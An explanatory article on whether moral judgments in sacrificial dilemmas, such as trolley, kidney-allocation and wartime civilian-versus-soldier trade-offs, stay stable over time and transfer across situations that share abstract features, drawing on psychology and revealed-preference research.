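# How Moral Preferences Transfer Across Situations That Share Abstract Features

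## What does it mean for a moral preference to transfer?

A moral preference is a tendency to favour one option over another on moral grounds, such as a painful truth over a comforting lie, or one death over five. The preference transfers when a choice in one situation predicts the same agent's choice in another, and predictive transfer is the degree to which it does. People assume some transfer in everyday life. An employer who sees an applicant return a lost wallet may trust the applicant with the till, though the two situations look very different. Psychologists have studied such inferences with imagined dilemmas and with records of actual conduct. Philosophers have asked which cases deserve the same verdict, and computer scientists recently began testing language models on the dilemmas.

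Much of this work uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person or a few would save more. The most famous goes back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men at work on one track and one on the other. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a passer-by instead. In the switch case, the passer-by can divert the trolley from the five onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path. Thomson thought it permissible for the passer-by to throw the switch, and reported that everybody she had asked rejected the push.

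Later samples are less unanimous but show the same pattern. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 website visitors. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The visitors chose to take part, and young, educated men were heavily over-represented, so the percentages are a poor guide to whole populations. In every country, however, a larger share endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

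The switch case can be retold without a trolley. Thomson also describes lethal fumes that escape from the heating system of a building next to a hospital and drift towards a room with five patients. Someone can deflect them towards a room with one. She thinks this is permissible because the case seems to her "in all relevant respects like" the switch. In both cases, five people will die unless someone redirects the threat towards one person, that person's death is a side effect of the rescue, and nobody touches the victim. Abstract features are properties like these, which situations with different stories can share. The trolley, the fumes and the hospital are surface features, which a writer can change without changing the abstract features. Situations are structurally similar when they share the abstract features under study but differ in their surface features.

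### Alike in which respects?

The words "under study" matter, as another of Foot's cases shows. Five hospital patients will live if the staff make a certain gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. A researcher who records only the number of lives, the use of force and whether the death is a means or a side effect will find no difference between this case and the switch case. Yet Foot and Thomson both think it wrong to make the gas.

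Thomson and Foot explain the difference with different features. For Thomson, whoever throws the switch redirects an existing threat, while whoever makes the gas creates a new one. Foot contrasts the duty to avoid injury with the weaker duty to bring aid. Her tram driver will injure somebody on either track and should injure as few people as possible, whereas the hospital would injure one patient to aid five. Both proposals separate the gas case from the tram case, but they give different results for a passer-by at the switch. Because the passer-by injures nobody by standing still, they resemble the hospital staff on Foot's feature but the driver on Thomson's.

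In a variant called the loop, the side track circles back towards the five, and the trolley stops short of them only because it hits the one. The loop resembles the switch case because it involves no personal force, but it also resembles the footbridge case because the victim's body stops the trolley. Awad and colleagues found that 72% of respondents favoured acting in the loop, a share between those for the switch and the footbridge.

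When someone answers two supposedly similar cases differently, the person may be inconsistent, or the researcher may have left out a feature that the person cares about. Finding out which requires further cases that vary one feature at a time. Such experiments have identified a few features that regularly affect people's judgments. *Sensitivity to moral principles predicts both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies* names three: people are more averse to causing harm than to allowing it, to harming directly than indirectly, and to harm as a means than to harm as a by-product. Individuals differ in how sensitive they are to each, which makes their judgments harder to predict.

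### Stability, consistency, coherence and carry-over

People who call someone's moral judgments "consistent" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Temporal stability means giving the same answer to the same case on different occasions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, treat it as a minimum requirement. If a person's values anchor their judgment across different situations, those values should at least produce the same judgment when the same scenario is repeated. A changed answer is not always a fault, since the person may have found a good reason for it. But changes without reasons limit what a single answer can reveal about a person's values.

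The psychologist Barbara Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, distinguishes two kinds of cross-situational consistency: absolute consistency, in which a person behaves the same way in every situation, and relative consistency, in which people keep their rank order even if the situation changes everyone's behaviour. If one person is more domineering than another at work, relative consistency requires the same order at home, even if both are much milder there. Researchers mostly test relative consistency, and the long dispute over situationism, the view that features of the situation explain moral behaviour better than broad character traits do, is largely about how much of it there is. Krahé points out that if two people in a group of four change dramatically between situations while the other two hardly change, the rank order may well collapse. Low consistency in a group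 therefore doesn't show whether any particular member behaved consistently.

Coherence, by contrast, is a property of a single person's choices. A feature weight is a number for how much an abstract feature counts in an agent's choices, and the choices cohere if one set of weights fits them all. Someone who throws the switch and refuses to push the man gives opposite answers but may be entirely coherent, provided that using a person as a means carries enough weight. (Krahé uses the word more loosely, for behaviour that varies across situations in a systematic and individually predictable way.)

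A carry-over effect is a change in the judgment of one case caused by having judged another first. A respondent who has just refused to push the man may also refuse to flip the switch, to avoid seeming inconsistent. The order of the questions has then produced an agreement that could be mistaken for a settled preference. Awad and colleagues showed their three trolley cases in random order, which spreads any carry-over evenly across the averages for the cases but cannot remove it from an individual visitor's three answers.

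### Correlation and its ceiling

The usual measure of cross-situational consistency is a correlation. Suppose a hundred people rate how willing they would be to sacrifice one person in each of two dilemmas. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is a number from −1 to 1. At 1, how far a person's rating is above or below the average in one dilemma exactly determines how far it is above or below the average in the other. At 0, a high rating in one dilemma is no reason to expect a high or low rating in the other. The correlation doesn't depend on the averages, so subtracting two points from everyone's second rating would not change it.

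How high a correlation can climb depends on the quality of the measurements. In research on individual differences, reliability is the extent to which a measure ranks people the same way each time, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain. They compute it as the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between people; random error and general drift between sessions make up the rest. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out what follows for correlations:

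observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Two dilemmas that measure exactly the same preference have a true correlation of 1, but if each has a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is only 0.5. If the true correlation is 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.4. A low observed correlation may therefore reflect weak transfer or just noisy questions. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation, but that estimate can be far off. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80 in which the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a real correlation cannot exceed 1.

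Reliability falls when measurements are noisy, but also when people hardly differ. Hedge and colleagues therefore describe a paradox, in which an effect that nearly everyone shows is ideal for an experimenter but nearly useless for telling people apart. The switch case comes close to this, since a yes-or-no answer only separates the minority who refuse from everyone else.

Yes-or-no answers also limit how strongly responses to two cases can correlate when the cases have different acceptance rates. If a population accepts the sacrifice at the average rates above, 81% for the switch and 51% for the push, and everyone willing to push the man would also throw the switch, then people's answers are as consistent as those rates allow. The correlation between the two sets of answers is still only 0.49, because 30% of the population says yes to one case and no to the other. Graded ratings reduce this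 problem, as does aggregation, which means averaging many choices so that chance differences between occasions cancel out.

### A simple model of choice

To say what a person will do in a new case, a theory needs some rule that leads from features to choices. The simplest in common use has two steps. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, begin by giving each option a value, the weighted sum of its features:

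value = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

They then take the difference between the values of the two options, which one may call the advantage of acting, and turn it into a probability by the logistic rule:

probability of acting = 1 / (1 + e^(−advantage))

With no advantage either way, the probability is 50%. An advantage of 1 raises it to 73% and an advantage of 3 raises it to 95%, but no advantage raises it to 100%.

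Kim and colleagues built the model for the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The site has twenty kinds of character, which the model recodes into abstract features such as "young", "old" or "doctor". A weight estimated from one scenario then applies to every other scenario with the same feature, so the model can predict new choices as well as describe past ones. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, use a model of the same form, with a value for each character saved and penalties for breaches of principle, such as making the car swerve. Experiments can test whether real people's choices fit a single set of weights.

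Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, illustrate the model. Ana gives each net life saved a weight of 1, and Ben gives it 0.5. Both subtract 1 for killing anyone and another 2.5 for killing by force as a means. Doing nothing has a value of 0. At the switch, acting saves a net four lives, so its advantage is 4 − 1 = 3 for Ana and 2 − 1 = 1 for Ben. On the footbridge, each subtracts another 2.5.

| | Advantage of acting, switch | Probability of acting, switch | Advantage of acting, footbridge | Probability of acting, footbridge |
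|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.0 | 95% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Ben | 1.0 | 73% | −1.5 | 18% |

Both become far less willing to sacrifice, and the average probability falls from 84% to 40%. This is a mean-level shift, a change of situation that moves most people's answers in the same direction. Ana is still the more willing of the two in both cases. If we added a hundred people who differed in how they weigh lives but shared the two penalties, the advantages in the two cases would correlate perfectly, even though everyone had moved. A powerful situation can therefore occur together with high cross-situational consistency. Real respondents show a similar pattern. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian? (2017)*, people made 32 moral judgments across eight contexts of a kind that shifts their readiness to accept harm for the greater good, and they largely kept their places relative to one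 another.

The order holds in the example because Ana and Ben have the same penalty for using someone as a means. If Ana's penalty rises from 2.5 to 5, her probability of pushing falls to 12%, below Ben's, while her answer at the switch stays the same. Both people's preferences remain coherent. But nobody could have predicted the reversal from any number of their choices at the switch, because no one is used as a means there.

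A person can answer two cases differently even when the cases share all the same features. The deflected fumes have the same features as the switch, so under the model, Ben has a 73% chance of acting in each. If the two choices are independent draws, he will give the same answer to both only about 61% of the time, just as he would if he faced the switch case twice. His weights stay the same, but his chance of acting is close enough to 50% that his answers often differ. Ana's chance is further from 50%, so her answers would match about 91% of the time.

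The same measures apply to a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to assign probabilities to the next word, and that writes by choosing one word after another. To get a moral judgment, a researcher gives the model a written dilemma and a question, then either reads the reply or compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Replies can vary from run to run and with small changes of wording. However, the researcher can rule out carry-over between dilemmas by starting each one in a fresh conversation with no stored memory, which is impossible with a person who has already answered the previous question.

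## Do people judge the same dilemma, and similar dilemmas, consistently?

To measure how stable moral judgments are over time, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma one death would save five lives, and people rated whether the agent should go ahead on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 as neutral. The characters had new names in the second session, which made the stories harder to recognise.

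Averaged over the six dilemmas, the correlation between the two sessions was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14% crossed the neutral point, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale with only six steps, so most were more than slight shifts across the middle. A reversal rate of 14% is about what we would see if everyone were equally changeable and had a 92% chance of giving their usual answer on each occasion.

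The changes came from many respondents rather than a few erratic ones. About 46% of people reversed on none of the six dilemmas, 33% reversed on one, 16% on two, and about 5% on three or more.

The results for individual dilemmas show why a correlation alone can mislead. In the transplant case, a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Only 8% of people reversed their judgment of this case, the lowest rate of the six dilemmas, yet its correlation between sessions was 0.61, the second lowest. The footbridge case had slightly more reversals (10%) but a higher correlation (0.72). The paradox that Hedge and colleagues describe would explain this pattern if nearly everyone condemns the surgeon in both sessions.

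Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas don't seem to be unusually unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their result with published figures for other moral questionnaires, whose correlations between sessions ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. But some researchers use a single dilemma to decide whether a person is a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is whatever produces the most well-being overall. On these figures, about one respondent in seven would get a different label a week later.

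### Did people change their minds for a reason?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the same people back for a third session to find out whether the changes came from thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them with others. They argued that a change of mind based on reasons should last, but the changes mostly didn't. People who had reversed their judgment of a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again by the third, compared with people who hadn't, and a second reversal returned them to the side they had started on.

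The other evidence also makes most of the instability over these weeks look more like wavering than learning. Tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness did not predict who would change a rating. About 16% of people said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, but those who said so and did change a rating made only 17% of the changes between the first two sessions, hardly more than their share of the sample. However, people are poor at reporting their own reasoning. The respondents also received no new arguments, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite other experiments in which a good counterargument did change minds, so reasons may still be able to change moral judgments.

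### Which patient gets the kidney?

In a sacrificial dilemma, people choose whether to act or stand by. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) instead had people choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Online participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second after exclusions.

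The second study gives the clearer picture. One of its repeated pairs set a patient who would gain 20 years of life, had one elderly dependent and could work 30 hours a week against another who would gain 10 years, had no dependents and could not work. Almost everyone chose the same patient every time. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's own more frequent answer, so that the lowest possible value is 50%, and on the three pairs of this easy kind it averaged 99% or more. On three pairs that divided the participants, it averaged between 86% and 88%. (The resemblance to the 14% of reversals above is partly an accident of measurement. Given how widely people differed in stability, two answers by the same person to one of these contested pairs would disagree nearer to one time in five.)

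Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights from all of that person's choices and used them to score both patients in each pair. People chose more consistently when the two scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43 on the contested pairs), as the logistic rule predicts. Haste does not explain the inconsistency, because on the contested pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, about 14 seconds against 9 on one of them. Complexity does not explain it well either, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, just as the contested pairs did.

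For anyone trying to learn a person's preferences from their choices, close calls show most precisely how the person trades one feature against another, but they are also the cases where a single answer is least reliable.

Boerstler and colleagues also asked whether people kept the same way of deciding across sessions. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, then used the models to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in the second study). Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of the pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people.

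That comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. Each model used to compare a person with themselves was based on a single session, while the models used to compare different people were based on all of their sessions, so sampling error lowered self-agreement more. The researchers also simulated a decision-maker who followed one fixed rule without error, and models from separate sessions still agreed on only 89% of the pairs. The real shortfall is therefore nine percentage points, from 89% to 80%, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change their decision-making model from session to session.

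*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes noise in a person's responses, which grows when two options have nearly equal value, from noise in their preferences, where the weights they give to different features vary from one occasion to the next. Noisy responses could also explain why people don't follow a rule perfectly, even if their weights are fixed. The distinction matters for prediction because asking more questions will eventually reveal fixed weights, but if the weights change, there is no single set to find.

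### The same people in different contexts

Helzer and colleagues' *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* provides evidence on similar cases. Its Study 1 was another test of stability over time. In it, 122 adults answered yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas, then answered the same five again at least eight days later. Each person's average over the five correlated at 0.66 between the two sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also reported 0.66, but theirs was the typical correlation for a single dilemma rated on a seven-point scale. An average of five answers should be more reliable than any one of them, so the correlation for a single yes-or-no answer in Study 1 was probably well below 0.66.

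In Studies 2A and 2B, 130 and 327 adults, respectively, made 32 judgments across eight contexts, and they largely kept their standing relative to one another. When the researchers averaged each person's judgments, consistency was nearly perfect. Helzer and colleagues conclude that context affects how people apply a principle to a particular case but does not replace the principle.

*Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) tested how far context can change people's answers by giving 71 undergraduates 14 dilemmas, each in three versions. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers in a cellar when a baby starts to cry. Its cries will give everyone away, and covering its mouth will smother it. The standard version put the respondent, five others and the baby in danger. The catastrophe version raised the five to nineteen, and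 the vivid version kept the original number but described the baby struggling for breath. Each student saw all three kinds of version, but never the same dilemma twice.

On a scale from 0 (a firm refusal to sacrifice) to 1 (a firm willingness), the averages were 0.37 for the vivid versions, 0.45 for the standard ones and 0.54 for the catastrophes. Nearly everyone would count the number of lives as a relevant abstract feature, so the higher average for catastrophes isn't a sign of inconsistency. The lower average for the vivid versions is harder to reconcile with consistency, because vividness doesn't change who lives or dies. The average rose by 0.17 from the vivid to the catastrophe versions, almost as much as the standard deviation between people of about 0.19 (roughly, how far a typical person was from the average). Context and person therefore mattered to a similar degree here, though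 some of the spread between people must be noise, since each student answered only four or five dilemmas of each kind.

Many students also did not shift in this way. Of the 71 students, 46 were less willing to sacrifice in the vivid versions than in the standard ones, and 48 were more willing in the catastrophes. Random variation in answers may explain some of the rest, but people also differ in what influences their judgments. Students who relied more on deliberation than on intuition were more willing to sacrifice (a correlation of 0.39, rising to 0.47 in the vivid versions). Those who agreed more with general rules such as "One should never psychologically or physically harm another person" were less willing (−0.32). That last correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, so the principles that students endorsed predicted their judgments of cases only weakly.

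The wording of the questions can even reverse which people are more willing to accept a trade-off. Bartels describes his earlier work with Douglas Medin on people who regard certain losses, such as the extinction of a fish species, as unacceptable however great the benefits. These people were less willing than others to sacrifice some species to save more when the questions drew attention to the harmful act, but more willing when the questions drew attention to the losses the act would avert. Bartels explains that they care more than others both about not harming fish and about how many fish survive. Each procedure brings out one of these concerns, so someone who had seen the results of only one would have wrongly predicted which group would be more willing in the other.

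### Sacrificing a stranger and helping a stranger

Helzer and colleagues found consistency within one kind of question, about whether to harm some people to benefit more. Answers that accept the harm are called utilitarian, but under utilitarianism people should also count everyone's well-being equally, including that of strangers abroad, and so give up a great deal for them. Does a person who would push the man off the footbridge also tend to hold these views?

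In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) collected 94 statements from the literature on utilitarianism, asked 11 moral philosophers to review them, and gave the 77 that remained to 960 adults online. The answers fell into clusters, and the researchers trimmed the two central ones into the short Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. One part measures what they call instrumental harm, for example by asking whether people agree that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. The other measures impartial beneficence, for example by asking whether they agree that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when donating it could do a lot of good.

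In the general population, the two tendencies were independent, so a person's view on harming one to help several hardly predicts their view on donating. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Those with stronger psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm, and more religious people scored higher on impartial beneficence. Among moral philosophers, however, the two tendencies were closely associated. Studying the theory may lead people to bring the two attitudes into line, or people who already hold both, or neither, may be more drawn to philosophy. Comparing philosophers with other people cannot distinguish between these explanations.

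Agreeing with a general statement differs from judging a case, so dilemmas are a useful check on the questionnaire. In *Contrasting two models of utilitarian reasoning*, Antoniou, Romero-Kornblum and colleagues (2023) gave 275 healthy older adults three kinds of dilemma. In some, respondents chose whether to make a personal sacrifice, such as donating blood repeatedly to keep someone alive. In others, they chose between a close relation and strangers, such as a nephew and six people. In the rest, they chose whether to violate someone's rights, for example by throwing an injured passenger off a boat to save the others. Willingness to make personal sacrifices was unrelated to willingness to violate rights, as the two-part account predicts. But people who would put six strangers before a nephew tended to give the utilitarian answer in both other kinds of dilemma, although the account predicted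 no link with violating rights. The two tendencies are therefore less clearly separate in dilemmas than in the questionnaire.

Psychologists who defend sacrificial dilemmas reply that the usual score mixes two motives. Suppose Carl and Dina each approve half of the sacrifices that would save more lives. A researcher then adds dilemmas in which the same harm would achieve very little. Carl rejects all of these, but Dina still approves half. An ordinary set of sacrificial dilemmas would give them the same score, even though Carl responds to the good that the harm would do and Dina is just less troubled by harm. A method called process dissociation uses both kinds of dilemma to estimate the two motives separately. On this view, sacrificial judgments are linked to concern for the greater good, but respondents like Dina obscure the link.

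Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, applied this method to dilemmas in which either the respondent or somebody else bears the harm, and linked a reflective thinking style to utilitarian judgments in both. This partly supports the reply. But two tendencies can each correlate moderately with reflectiveness and still hardly correlate with each other, so a common source does not mean that a researcher could predict a person's donations from their answer to the footbridge dilemma. On this reply, a better predictor would be the person's sensitivity to consequences, measured separately from their aversion to harm.

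### When a familiar setting turns an effect around

In the research on contexts, everyone agreed about which features the cases shared. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, found that a feature can lose its usual effect even when its description stays the same. They started from an earlier experiment on the switch case, in which 84% of people thought that a passenger on the runaway train may divert it, but only 65% thought that a bystander may. Unlike a passenger, who is already part of the situation, a bystander could stay out of it.

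The researchers then tested a dilemma with the same structure, set in a television game show. A ball rolls towards the tokens of five contestants, who will lose their prize money unless someone presses a button that sends the ball towards one other contestant's token. The person with the button is either another contestant, whose own winnings are safe, or a member of the audience. Each of the 1,215 respondents read one scenario. In the train scenario, they again rated the act as more right for the passenger than for the bystander. When each contestant stood to lose £200,000, the effect reversed, and respondents rated pressing the button as more right for the audience member than for the contestant. With £10 at stake, the difference was too small to be reliable.

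Nobody in this experiment judged both settings, so it cannot show that any individual was inconsistent. It does show that being a participant rather than an onlooker is unlikely to have the same moral weight in every setting. Gold and colleagues suggest that the role carries different rights in the two settings. A passenger may seem entitled to take charge of a driverless train, while a contestant who knocks out a fellow contestant may seem to be overstepping. People also attributed more blame and intention to whoever pressed the button than to whoever diverted the train. The two stories were similar on the features the researchers listed, but readers appear to have taken other features into account.

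Gold and colleagues next staged the £10 game for real, with 202 people in a laboratory. Among observers who took a side, 67% thought that a player should press the button and 47% thought that an audience member should. This difference was in the same direction as in the train scenario and the opposite direction from the imagined game show, but it was only just statistically significant. Observers' ratings of how right or wrong the act was showed no effect of role. On average, those ratings fell on the "wrong" side of the scale, even though many of the same observers thought that the person should press the button. Because observers judged the same act differently depending on the question, studies that compare "permissible" in one situation with "should" in another need to be read with caution.

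### What averaging gains and what it hides

People look far more consistent when their answers are averaged, because the effects of passing tiredness or distraction on single answers tend to cancel. Nearly everyone in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study changed some ratings, but few reversed more than one or two judgments, as one would expect if such accidents affect everybody now and then. The near-perfect consistency in Helzer and colleagues' studies is therefore compatible with a one-in-seven chance of reversal on a single dilemma. That consistency is in a person's general willingness to sacrifice, and it is much less useful for predicting their verdict on one particular case.

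A general score also doesn't show which sacrifices a person accepts. In a set of eight dilemmas, the victim's death might be a side effect in four and a means of saving others in the other four, with five people saved in half of each group and fifty in the other half. Someone who accepts only the sacrifices where the death is a side effect would score 50%, and so would someone who accepts only those that save fifty people. Both apply a simple rule consistently, but they disagree about half of the dilemmas.

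*Reduced utilitarian willingness to violate personal rights during the COVID-19 pandemic* compares answers from 2014 and 2020, using the same three kinds of dilemma as Antoniou and colleagues. The total score hardly changed, but respondents in 2020 were less willing to violate somebody's rights for the greater good, a shift that the total alone would not have revealed. The shift may not be general, since *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19* reports no change in April or September 2020, either in sacrificial dilemmas or on the two parts of the Oxford scale.

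Averaging over people can also make disagreement look like indifference. In one of the contested kidney pairs, 53% of all choices went to one patient and 47% to the other. If everyone had chosen at random, individual stability would have been not far above 50%, but it was 86%. Most participants had a fairly firm preference between the two patients, but they disagreed about which one it should be.

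## Do a person's moral trade-offs fit one set of weights?

Researchers can fit feature weights to a person's choices, as Boerstler and colleagues did with the kidney patients. But the fitting produces a best set of weights even if the person didn't trade the features off consistently. And if the weights fit badly, the person may still have consistent preferences that don't follow the formula. Economists avoid both problems with revealed preference, a method that infers people's preferences from their choices and checks whether those choices are consistent with each other, without assuming a particular formula.

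The check is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If someone picks option x when y is available, the choice reveals that the person considers x at least as good as y. If the person also passes up something better than y, the choice reveals that they consider x strictly better than y. GARP forbids cycles, so if a chain of choices shows that x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, no other choice may show that z is strictly better than x. People who always choose the best available option by a single fixed ranking never violate GARP.

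### Twenty-one ways to end a war

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) applied GARP to a sacrificial dilemma. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A uses only conventional weapons, millions of soldiers will die, all conscripts and about half from each side. If A also bombs B's civilians, B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. Unlike the trolley cases, this dilemma allows compromises. In one version, A can spare all the civilians and let 6 million soldiers die, sacrifice 4 million civilians and save every soldier, or choose one of three options in between.

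Two choices are enough to violate GARP. Suppose that in this version a respondent sacrifices all 4 million civilians to save the 6 million soldiers, rejecting an option that would have spared 2 million civilians and saved 3 million soldiers. In another version, sacrificing 2 million civilians would save 7 million soldiers, but the respondent spares all the civilians and saves no soldiers.

If it is always better for more people in either group to survive, no ranking of the outcomes can produce both choices. In the first choice, the respondent preferred saving 6 million soldiers and no civilians to saving 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians, which must be better than saving 2 million civilians alone. In the second, the respondent preferred saving 2 million civilians alone to saving 7 million soldiers, which must be better than saving 6 million. Saving 6 million soldiers would therefore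 have to be both better and worse than saving 2 million civilians. The respondent sacrificed civilians when each civilian death saved 1.5 soldiers, but refused when each would have saved 3.5.

Guzmán and colleagues gave 21 versions of the dilemma to 1,745 American adults and asked what they felt was morally right. The versions put between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Everyone answered all the versions in two frames. In the baseline frame, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

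About 71% of respondents chose a compromise in at least one frame. Few did so by accident, since 85% of those who compromised in a given frame did so at least three times. The share of respondents with no GARP violations was 71% in the baseline frame, 77% when the civilians supported the war and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered.

The researchers simulated several kinds of respondents to find out how demanding the test was. Some answered at random. Others drew each answer from the real answers to that version, so they reacted to the numbers as people did on average but had no ranking of their own. A third kind copied a real respondent who had no violations, but with one answer changed at random. A respondent could commit up to 152 violations. The results for the baseline frame follow.

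| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Respondents who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: average reaction to the numbers | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent, with one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The row for people who compromised is the most informative, because anyone who always spares the civilians, or always sacrifices them, cannot violate GARP. Of the respondents, 367 did one or the other throughout both frames.

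Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an unconscious system that weighs moral values and picks the best available option. They argue that nobody could stay this consistent by deliberate effort, because it would mean keeping track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. But someone who always sacrificed half the civilians to save half the soldiers would also be consistent, apart from small rounding errors, without weighing anything. Such a habit may explain some individuals' choices, but it cannot explain the overall results, because respondents saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

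The session took about 15 minutes, so the results are compatible with the wavering that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found over a week. A person may apply one ranking today and a slightly different one a week later.

### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues also used the compromises to test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that an emotional alarm makes people refuse to sacrifice anyone, while deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits makes them accept the sacrifice. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the alarm acts as an absolute demand, which people cannot weigh against other values, and had called for a test of the idea. Guzmán and colleagues argue that if the idea is right, nobody should feel that a compromise is the right answer, because a compromise violates the demand and still doesn't save the most lives.

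Greene replied in a letter that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". He pointed to earlier work in which people combine their aversion to an act with an assessment of its benefits. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had passed over their main result, which was that the compromises were consistent with one another as well as common. The simulations show that reacting to the numbers is not enough to produce such consistency. They also argue that the version of the theory Greene cites is too vague to predict which compromise anyone would choose.

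The reply succeeds against a theory of absolute demands, at least for the many people who compromised. It is weaker against a theory in which emotion and reasoning each contribute a value and the person picks the option with the highest total, because such a person would also satisfy GARP. Greene's theory would need to be more specific for anyone to distinguish the two accounts, and Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, complain that it is too loose to rule out any pattern of results. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts that the theory needs revision but maintains that strong evidence supports distinct emotional and rational processes, most notably evidence from patients with brain lesions. Either account allows a person to have stable weights, so someone who only wants to predict choices doesn't need to settle the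 dispute.

### How the weights change with consent

GARP can show that some ranking fits a person's choices, but predicting a new choice requires a particular one. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers. They call it a rightness function, because it gives each outcome a level of rightness v:

v = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here c is the number of civilians who survive and s the number of soldiers saved. The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two groups count equally. The other parameter, σ, determines how strongly people respond when each civilian death saves more soldiers. It came out at about 2 in every frame, which simplifies the formula to a sum of square roots:

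v = √(αc) + √((1−α)s)

Each additional survivor in a group therefore adds less than the one before, which is why the formula produces compromises. Under a plain weighted sum, αc + (1−α)s, the best choice would be to sacrifice either all the civilians or none of them, except when the two options are tied.

The estimates of α were 0.49 when the civilians supported the war, 0.61 when neither group was willing and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. What they imply is easiest to see in one version, where 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian death saves two of them, so that saving them all would cost 3 million civilian lives. At the best compromise, sacrificing one more civilian would lose exactly as much rightness as saving two more soldiers would gain. If r is the number of soldiers saved per civilian, and σ is 2, this condition gives:

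share of soldiers saved = r(1−α) / (r(1−α) + α)

| | α | Soldiers saved | Civilians sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians support the war | 0.49 | 4.1 million | 2.0 million |
| Neither group is willing | 0.61 | 3.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |

The same weights can be applied to new numbers. Suppose that 7 million soldiers are at risk, each civilian death saves 3.5 of them, and neither group is willing. With α still at 0.61, the recommended share of soldiers to save rises from 56% in the first case to 69%, or 4.8 million. The formula also implies that this share depends on r but not on how many soldiers are at risk, and the average answers followed this pattern closely.

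But the weights for one frame give the wrong answer in another. For an army of volunteers, the baseline weights predict that people would save 3.4 million soldiers, while the weights for that frame predict 2.0 million. The two frames involve the same numbers of lives but differ in a moral relation, namely whether the people at risk had consented to the danger.

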